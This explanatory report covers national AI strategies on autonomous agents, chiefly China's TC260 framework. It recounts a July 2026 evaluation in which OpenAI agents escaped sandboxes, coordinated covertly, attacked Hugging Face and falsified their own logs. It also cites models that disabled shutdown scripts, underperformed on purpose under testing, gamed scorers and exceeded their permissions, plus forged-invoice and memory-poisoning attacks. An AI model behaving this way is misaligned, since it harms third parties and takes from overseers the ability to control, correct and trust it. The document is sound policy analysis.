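# National AI strategies and the threat from highly autonomous AI systems

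## National AI strategies and AI systems that act on their own

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence. It usually covers research funding, computing capacity, skills, the use of AI in public services and the risks the government plans to manage. The early plans, from 2017 onward, dealt mostly with growth. Since 2025, some governments have added provisions on AI systems that pursue a goal for hours or days with little human direction, and that may attack computers or escape their operators' control while doing so.

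A national AI strategy seldom obliges companies to do anything on its own. Any obligations come from the orders, laws and official frameworks that carry it out, so "national AI strategy" here includes those documents.

### Instruments and their legal force

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A government or ministry | Nobody outside government; it steers budgets and gives ministries work to do | Political embarrassment at most |
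| Voluntary framework | A ministry, regulator or other public body | Nobody, unless a company signs up or a contract requires it | Damage to reputation, perhaps a lost contract |
| Technical standard | A standards body, usually with members from industry | Nobody by itself | Depends on the law or contract that refers to it |
| Executive order | A head of government, most familiarly the US president | Government agencies; companies only where an existing statute gives the executive power over them | Discipline within government, or penalties under that statute |
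| Statute | A legislature | Everyone whom it names | Whatever penalties it contains, which courts enforce |

These labels are an imperfect guide to practice. A company may find a voluntary framework hard to refuse when the government that wrote it also buys the company's products or licenses its exports. A statute may contain principles but no penalties. Standards gain force when a legislature treats compliance with a named standard as evidence of compliance with the law, because most companies would rather follow the standard than prove compliance some other way. Executive orders are also less durable than statutes, because a new president can revoke an order in a day, while repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature.

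The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary. A few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several governments have also set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise ministers. Their official names and powers vary by country.

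### What makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent plans and takes actions with software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a programmer's command line, to reach a goal that someone gave it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, similarly describes agents in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) as systems that go beyond producing content to carry out complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change.

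An AI agent's degree of autonomy depends on how long it works before a person looks at the result, how many of its steps need approval, and how much it can access from where it runs. A highly autonomous AI system is an agent, or a group of agents, that completes long tasks with little or no human direction after the start. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By July 2026, agents at OpenAI were running joint projects that lasted for days. A government that wrote its plan in early 2025 was therefore planning for much weaker systems than the plan now has to cover.

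### Three dangers that plans often run together

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system as a tool. In February 2026, according to GAO, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack, and reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. The attacker intended the attack, and AI made them able to carry it out.

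An agent can also attack something while pursuing a legitimate task, even though nobody asked it to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a small example. An agent that had to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that still scores well. The instruction was harmless, and there was no criminal to deter or prosecute.

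A cyberattack is autonomous if an AI system chooses and carries out the steps itself, whether or not a person wanted the attack.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. In a hypothetical case, an agent copies itself onto rented computers in several countries, pays the rent with money it earns online, and keeps running after its developer shuts down the original. No publicly known incident has gone that far. The experts whose views they report disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. Some find it implausible, while others think it is likely or serious enough to justify preparing for it now.

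Some of that disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, accelerate dramatically. The use of AI systems to help build more capable ones is usually called recursive self-improvement. It matters for loss of control because people would have less time to notice a fault in one generation of models before the next arrived.

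Another part of the disagreement is over what "loss of control" means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is. Some of the definitions they collect say control is lost when human oversight fails to constrain a system, while others say it is lost when a system actively undermines the people overseeing it. Another group they cite instead rates incidents by severity and persistence. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, because AI has disrupted it, even if no AI system has gained power over anyone. They add that such losses have been possible for a long time.

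That definition is probably too broad for reading government documents, since it covers both a bad software failure and a permanent catastrophe. The two scales are more useful, because an official who writes "loss of control" may mean an agent that exceeds its permissions for an afternoon or the end of human authority over a technology, and the two call for very different measures. From here on, the phrase has the narrower meaning that Bengio and colleagues give it, unless a government plainly means something milder.

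### Testing, tracing and limiting an agent

Most of the plans rely on some mix of evaluation, traceability and guardrails. To see what each involves, suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads each emailed invoice, compares it with the purchase order and prepares a bank transfer.

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards hold. The company would build a test environment, or sandbox, which is an isolated computer system, and fill it with invented suppliers and play money. To measure ability, staff would run a few hundred invoices through the agent and count the errors. To find out how it tends to behave, they would remove a purchase order and watch whether the agent asks a colleague or makes up the missing number. To test a safeguard, they would slip in a forged invoice containing an instruction to change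 a supplier's bank details, and check that the payment system refuses. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a pass is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards which system did what, on whose authority and by what steps. If an agent working under an accountant's login sends €40,000 to the wrong account, the bank's records will show that the accountant made the payment. A traceable agent has its own identity. The company records who gave it the task and within what limits. It also logs every document the agent opens and every action it takes, and stores the log where the agent cannot alter it. Little of this is routine yet, and GAO lists more research on identity management for agents among its options for policymakers.

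Guardrails are technical and organisational limits on what a system may do. The invoice agent might have permission to prepare transfers but not to edit suppliers' bank details. A manager might have to approve any payment above €5,000, and someone on duty might be able to cut the agent's access to the bank at once. The safeguards that rely on people are fragile, since a manager who receives 300 approval requests an hour will end up approving all of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (the Five Eyes) have warned that agents often have excessively broad access and behave unpredictably. They also warn that agents may act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

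Each measure also depends on the others. Nobody knows when to cut an agent's access unless someone is watching a log, and the log is of little use if the only available response is to switch off the whole company's payments. The largest test of these measures so far came from an AI developer's laboratory.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the platform during an evaluation.

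OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could turn software weaknesses into working attacks. To learn what the models could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents, but some agents got around both barriers.

The most detailed outside account comes from two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously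 believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and OpenAI has called the new figure accurate. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of those that joined in had received tasks with no solution, an accident of how the test was built. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they had also read the published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out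 how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into the other company's systems.

These models write out their intermediate reasoning as text, which the investigators could read. Agents noted that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Many of these agents could tell what was permitted, which is a problem for any safety plan that relies on that ability.

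Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they assessed. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the team saw no successful change to the master record from which the transcripts came, and that agents rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. The master record therefore survived on this occasion even though agents were trying to falsify records, a harder condition than most rules on record-keeping assume.

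People were slow to notice. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for one another in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents. The company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its own role on July 21. By then the agents had taken a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI, which has called the episode a "warning shot", stopped the test runs, quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some training of new models.

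By the definitions above, this was an attack that nobody asked for, and it fell short of loss of control. Agents acted for days without effective supervision, but OpenAI could end the runs and lock the model away once it understood what was happening. The main attack began on July 11, eight days before the alert, and how reassuring OpenAI's ability to stop it is depends on how much weight one gives to that delay.

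The evidence has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say that, apart from the redactions they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its remit did not include judging whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The counts are best read as estimates, but OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main events.

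The most important detail for governments may be that the model that drove this attack was a research model for internal use, which OpenAI did not intend to release. Testing schemes commonly take effect when a company is about to offer a model to the public, and a duty that begins then would not have covered this one. The harm also occurred during the sort of test that such schemes call for. The problem does not seem limited to one company, since the Washington Examiner notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within about a month.

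### Attacks by people who use agents

While OpenAI was repairing its systems, ordinary attackers were acquiring AI agents. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving software packages that direct AI agents through an attack. Developers originally wrote these packages to help companies test their own defences. Attackers combine them with access to commercial models that middlemen resell illegally, or with cheap and capable open-weight models. The developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models and no company can switch them off. One of the packages was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

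The NCSC attributes the rise to agents that work fast, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. They exploit no new kinds of weakness and give a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier. Established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin reports no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

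Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in the number of software flaws that vendors were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. This can be consistent with the November 24 warning, which concerns old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, that attackers can use without any newly discovered flaw.

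The GAO assessment, also from November, describes an emerging trend of using agents to carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. Besides the attack with stolen passwords, it cites a case from June 2026 in which attackers had built a laboratory where AI agents searched security research for new techniques, tried malicious code against different security products and reported the results. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, which makes it harder for governments to base rules on such an assessment. It sets out 16 policy options without ranking them. Two would limit the AI tools that defenders use, one by requiring human authorisation for consequential actions and the other by restricting autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified.

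The British and American findings describe a different problem from the one at OpenAI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Strong passwords, prompt software updates, controls on access to powerful models and ordinary policing all help against such actors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a hostile actor. Better isolation inside the developer's laboratory and earlier detection of the problem would have helped in that case. A government can be well prepared for one of these problems and have no measures against the other.

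### Which plans, and why these

This section covers nine countries and the European Union. China and the United States come first because their companies build most of the leading models. The United Kingdom has a state institute that tests such models and measures their ability to attack computers. The European Union places binding duties on developers, in addition to its member states' own plans. Japan and South Korea have passed framework laws, Singapore has published rules of practice for organisations that deploy agents, and Canada, Australia and India have growth strategies that include safety provisions. For each, the section describes what danger the government names, who must test systems and when, how anyone can trace a system's actions, what limits apply, who can stop a system, and whether any of this is binding.

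These ten strategies are not a representative sample. The selection favours governments that have written about autonomous systems, or whose companies and testers affect what others can do. All ten govern large or wealthy economies. None is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, although Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates all have nominees on the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues' review estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and governments there may have good reasons to put other things first. If six of the ten plans require some form of testing, that doesn't show what share of the world's governments do.

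## China: a safety framework that names loss of control

China adopted its national AI plan in 2017 and aimed it mainly at research and industry. Most of what the government has since written about autonomous systems is in lower-ranking documents. The most detailed of these is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024. In May 2026 the CAC and other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions that deal only with AI agents.

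Neither document is a statute. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the policy site Geopolitechs, describes a regulator that issued rules on generative AI, has not rushed to add binding law since, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. One clear advantage is that a committee can rewrite a technical document within a year, so the 2026 version already covers incidents from that summer. But a company can ignore the framework without breaking the law.

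### How the passage on loss of control changed

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, traces the wording of the first two versions. The table puts that wording next to the third version's.

| Version | Released | What TC260 wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 9, 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control; nobody could rule this out |
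| 2.0 | September 15, 2025 | AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power; a new principle covers "preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 | September 14, 2026 | AI already shows a trend of speeding up its own progress; some models have reportedly resisted shutdown, misled testers or broken into outside systems |

In 2024 TC260 treated the scenario as remote and, according to Geopolitechs, filed it under the indirect effects of AI on society, alongside lost jobs, data centres' electricity use and students losing their creativity by relying too much on AI. Version 2.0 was more practical. It arranged more than 30 safety measures by stage of a system's life, including logs and a way to return a model to an earlier version, and listed kill switches among its technical measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think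 tank, treated version 2.0 as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk, and saw growing concern about loss of control in it. A commentary on the CAC's website later explained the new principle as a guard against threats to human survival.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. The committee asks for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. The preface gives no figures for this trend, so it is hard to tell how far the committee thinks it has gone.

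A less conspicuous change in how TC260 describes AI taking outside resources may matter more. In 2024 it imagined a future AI that would do this on its way to competing with humans. In 2026 it lists taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation as a model defect, alongside hallucination, and describes models doing so to finish a task. This requires neither a leap in intelligence nor self-awareness, and engineers can test for it now, which they could not do with the 2024 scenario. The framework still includes AI escaping human control altogether as a secondary risk.

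The Chinese word for "loss of control", *shikong*, covers both the milder and the narrow meaning of the term. In Principle 1.5, TC260 begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control, then calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control.

The same chapter makes promoting innovation the first priority, so none of this amounts to a call to slow down. The chapter recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that let companies make and correct mistakes. It also recommends research on shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI.

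### Models that resist shutdown or mislead testers

In a box on unintended autonomous behaviour, TC260 summarises incidents from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script after a user told them to shut down, and carried on with the task. Others noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others exploited faults in a test environment to raise their scores, got out of it and broke into real systems outside. TC260 names no company, but the last description matches the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

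The evidence is uneven, because a model that disables a shutdown script in an experiment shows what can happen under conditions researchers chose, while the intrusion happened to a working company. TC260 does not separate the two. It concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. This is awkward because the framework depends heavily on evaluation. Chinese officials also cannot treat the problem as purely American, since Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a British testing sandbox in August.

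### Four ways an agent can go wrong

Version 3.0 also gives AI agents their own heading. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says this is because models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks, and their actions on a network now have effects in the physical world.

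TC260 sorts the risks into four groups. The first covers identity and permissions. Someone may steal an agent's credentials or impersonate the agent, or its owner may give it more access than the task needs. The second covers planning. An agent may misunderstand what its user wants or depart from the intended plan, or an outsider may hijack its goal.

The third group covers tools. An attacker can tamper with a tool that the agent relies on or feed false data into the tool's answers, so that the agent does the wrong thing even if its own reasoning is sound. The fourth covers memory. Agents keep a short-term record of the current task and a longer-term store that they search later, and an attacker can steal from that store or plant something in it. Planted memories are especially troublesome because they can take effect days later. A forged invoice on Monday could leave behind the "fact" that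 a supplier has changed banks, and an agent that pays suppliers would use the wrong account on Friday, long after anyone had looked at the invoice.

Real accidents do not always fit one group. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026), a China Youth Daily report on keeping agents within safe limits, describes an accident that the Tsinghua University professor Xu Ke recounted at a national computing conference in autumn 2026. A student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data. The agent departed from its instructions, which is a planning fault, but it presumably also had access to a machine it did not need. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, told the same conference that agents are clever but naive and very easy to mislead, and that people instruct them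 in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to draw an exact boundary.

All four groups describe a single agent. TC260 discusses multiple machines under the heading of embodied AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other systems with a physical body. It warns that one machine's failure can spread through a fleet, and that machines together can behave in ways that none does alone. The agents that found a way to communicate at OpenAI had no bodies, and their collaboration fits none of the four groups well, although it was perhaps the most surprising part of the incident.

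### Attacks that begin with a legitimate task

Section 2.2.3 of the framework covers AI and cyberattacks. TC260 says that people with little training can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and that some may build autonomous cyberweapons and pass them on. It also says that defences are lagging behind. Much security software looks for known patterns, such as the signature of a previously identified virus, and may never detect an AI system that changes its method as it goes. TC260 adds that countries are developing AI at different speeds, which could upset the balance between them.

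Part of the Chinese government fears AI systems that are fully under a foreign power's control. The Straits Times reports that on September 13, 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos as examples of American systems that might seriously endanger the computer networks China most depends on.

The final item in section 2.2.3 describes an attack that no human requested. An agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms its own intention to attack and carries the attack out. TC260 writes that, in a severe case, the result could be a large-scale incident without any warning. It puts this kind of attack in a separate category from misuse. The word "intention" is contentious when applied to software, but the category does not depend on it.

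According to a second box, this can happen because developers give agents access to networks and files and let them run programs. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its sandbox and the live monitoring are too weak, faulty reasoning leads directly to a real operation. Advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks in research and tests, and have broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

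李 reports that Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the computing conference that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so responsibility must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind it. Yu wants every agent to have a digital identity that others can recognise, check and trace. This identity would show whose agent caused any damage, but not how to divide the blame between the developer that trained the model, the business that deployed it and the user who typed the request.

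### Grading and testing

TC260 wants stricter safeguards for riskier systems. It grades risk by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. The same capable agent would presumably rank as riskier in a hospital pharmacy than in a restaurant's booking service, and a booking agent as riskier with 200 million users than with 200. Appendix 1 sets out these grading principles. Appendix 2, the longest of the three, is a risk management framework for agents.

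Version 3.0 covers an agent's whole life cycle, from design and deployment through instructions, planning, tool use, memory and output to retirement, according to *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Including retirement is sensible because an attacker could use a forgotten agent whose passwords still work.

Officials described the testing arrangements in a state television report, which China National Radio's website (央广网) republished as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, set out three levels: companies assess their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Testing continues throughout a system's life, and the tests change as the technology does.

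This account does not tie testing to a company offering a model to the public, and TC260's own safety guidelines begin with research and development. The framework would therefore cover a model for internal use, like the one that drove the July break-in. Its weakness is that the company examines itself first. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, which is much weaker than requiring them to do so. China has also not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

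Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed to catch up on regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. These are basic tests for a country with so many models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

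As part of the same programme, the officials want companies to be able to find a problem, trace it to its source and deal with it. TC260 concedes that the reasoning of deep-learning systems is opaque, which makes faults hard to attribute and correct. Even if a good log shows that an agent paid the wrong account at 14:06 on somebody's instructions, the company may not be able to tell why the agent chose that account.

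### The May 2026 Opinions on agents

The Implementation Opinions define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act. They call for work on registration platforms, digital identities, declarations of what an agent can do, payments that comply with the rules, and limits on permissions and behaviour. An agent must not go beyond what its user has authorised, according to 虎嗅网.

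The user also keeps the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and developers should improve their ability to discover improper behaviour, intervene in it, block it and recover from it, The Straits Times reports. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a flight to Shanghai for no more than 5,000 yuan, and the agent might find a cheap fare and decide to spend the remainder on a hotel. A monitor discovers the problem by detecting the hotel booking, which the user never mentioned. The service intervenes by pausing the agent and asking the user, and it blocks the payment if the user says no or does not reply. If the money has already gone, recovery means cancelling the booking and getting a refund. Recovery is often the hardest step, since it may be impossible to restore a deleted database or contain a leaked file.

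People do not have a meaningful final say if they receive so many requests that they approve them without reading. The commentary in 虎嗅网 therefore proposes requiring human approval only for actions with serious consequences. It also distinguishes between an agent's reasoning ability, the number of steps it can take, and its authority to make decisions. Trial rules in Shanghai for agents that help supervise government procurement take the same approach. An agent may assist officials, but it may not make findings or decisions that the law reserves for them, and people must still review its work.

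Authority becomes harder to trace when agents delegate tasks to other agents. A personal agent might pass a flight booking to a travel agent, which calls a flight agent, which calls a payment agent. The commentary proposes that each agent in the chain receive the same permissions as the one before it, or fewer. The payment agent could then never spend more than 5,000 yuan, whatever instructions it received from the others. Permissions should also expire when the task ends. If something goes wrong, the operator should withdraw the specific ability at fault, such as access to payments, before considering shutting down the whole system.

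Some of the technical groundwork exists. In September 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's domain names, opened a platform that gives agents verifiable identities, using the same kind of certificates that websites use. The platform can confirm that an agent is who it claims to be, but it does not determine whether that agent should be allowed to move five million yuan. Alibaba's cloud business sells a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to use outside tools and checks each against the customer's policy. The gateway makes the final decision, regardless of how persuasive the agent's reasoning was. Assigning responsibility after an accident is the least developed of the parts that the commentary reviews.

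### Whether any of this binds companies

Framework 3.0 is voluntary. According to China Daily, Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, and expects companies that adopt it to win users' trust. A Chinese AI company would be unwise to ignore a benchmark that its regulator helped to write, but the regulator would need authority from another source to fine it for doing so.

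The status of the May Opinions is less obvious, and accounts describe them as both guidance and requirements. The Straits Times calls them guidelines but also writes that they "require" developers to improve their controls. The document's form suggests guidance. In Chinese government practice, an "opinion" is a policy document that gives officials and industry a direction, and under the Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties. Several provisions are also instructions to explore something, which are difficult to violate. The Opinions are best read as official policy with no penalties of their own. Regulators can pursue the same aims through binding laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, which now has a clause on AI.

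Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

### Standards in preparation

For now, these principles are most likely to become specific through technical standards. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. In early 2026, the research organisation Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it was waiting for the group's updated plan for AI safety standards and saw the plan's timing as an important sign of official intent.

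TC260 has also published a 90-page study of autonomous agents, which gives some idea of what agent standards might contain. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the study identifies 11 threats across an agent's ability to perceive, plan, remember and act, and matches each with countermeasures. These include limits on an agent's autonomy and the scope of its behaviour, and mechanisms that let people intervene in a running system.

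Testers are working on measurements to go with the standards. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released a second version of its safety benchmark. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. AI Safety in China reports that the new one adds tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A standard that limits autonomy needs an agreed way to test whether a model stays within the limit, although a benchmark does not oblige anyone to pass it.

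### Xi Jinping's speech and plans for an emergency

Xi Jinping raised the concern in July 2026 in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0, published two months later, contains the same four elements in the same order.

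*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from DigiChina, a forum of specialists at Stanford University, identifies the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. In January he had warned the Politburo about future technologies in general. The forum is cautious about interpreting the speech. Xi distinguished between inherent and secondary risks, and "inherent" might indicate a worry that models themselves behave unpredictably. But the word might mean much less, because Framework 3.0 uses the same pair of terms and its inherent risks include biased training data and foreign restrictions on chip sales. An official could therefore worry about inherent risks without having considered AI systems that deceive their developers.

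MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected Xi's words to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI, and its memo should be read with that purpose in mind. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), by contrast, reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The two accounts are compatible, because a government that believes it can control a technology still has good reason to prepare for accidents with it, as governments do with nuclear power.

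The emergency plans still lack detail. Principle 1.5 calls for monitoring, warning and response, but names no agency that would order a company to stop a system and no threshold for such an order. Developers apply the measures in version 2.0, such as kill switches and a return to an earlier version of a model, to their own products. In practice, the response in the first hours of an emergency will depend on the company, because it holds the logs and passwords.

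### Near-term faults and the larger danger

A sceptic could object, with good evidence, that most Chinese measures deal with ordinary operational faults and that loss of control is mentioned in a preface and little else. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's 90-page study concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The May Opinions list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. An earlier CAICT report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, and gave loss of control "medium-low priority", according to AI Safety in China. CAICT considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring.

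Framework 3.0 treats unauthorised access, deception of testers and resistance to shutdown as problems of current models. The study of agents includes limits on autonomy and ways to intervene, and CAICT's benchmark now tests for loss of control. Many of the measures work whatever the cause of the fault. For example, a payment gateway that blocks unauthorised transfers will do so whether the agent misread an invoice, obeyed a hidden instruction or was collecting money to rent computers for a copy of itself.

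This reply is persuasive up to a point. Permissions, gateways and blocking all depend on the agent running on machines that its operator controls. They could stop an agent from getting out, but they would do little about one that was already out, and for that case the published principles call only for an emergency response system. Self-improvement is a larger gap. TC260 warns about it in the preface, but permissions for individual actions do not limit how much of a company's research its models carry out. 李 reports that one speaker at the October conference suggested a rule that an AI system may improve itself but may not approve its own evolution. The speaker also suggested similar bans on systems that rewrite their ultimate goals or expand their own resources and permissions. These are good slogans, but nobody has yet turned them into rules that an inspector could check.

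Independent testing suggests that the gap is real. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### Talks with the United States

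An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another, so no national plan can address the whole problem. China and the United States held a government dialogue on AI in May 2024, but it then lapsed. They launched a new one in May 2026, and Concordia AI reported that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about it. The next occasion for talks was a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Washington in late September.

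In *AI Safety*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted that the AI talks between the U.S. and China would produce little agreement. The Center for American Progress was more hopeful, and suggested in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. By mid-October, Concordia AI was discussing what should come next for the talks.

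The main obstacle is pace. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that developers worldwide slow frontier development, which he said would require China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American firms because it regards AI as a core capability of a sovereign state. The article also notes that Beijing was issuing its own updated risk framework at about the same time. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. China's response is consistent with its framework, which makes innovation the first priority and so leaves little room for a slowdown, especially one that would preserve an American lead.

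Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. Thorbecke would like both countries to slow the race, but also argues for direct channels for their companies and researchers to share safety information. These channels would not require the governments to agree on pace, and they could save time in an emergency. In July, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of an intrusion and OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible, even though both companies are American and had no export controls or accusations of espionage between them.

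## United States: voluntary testing backed by executive power

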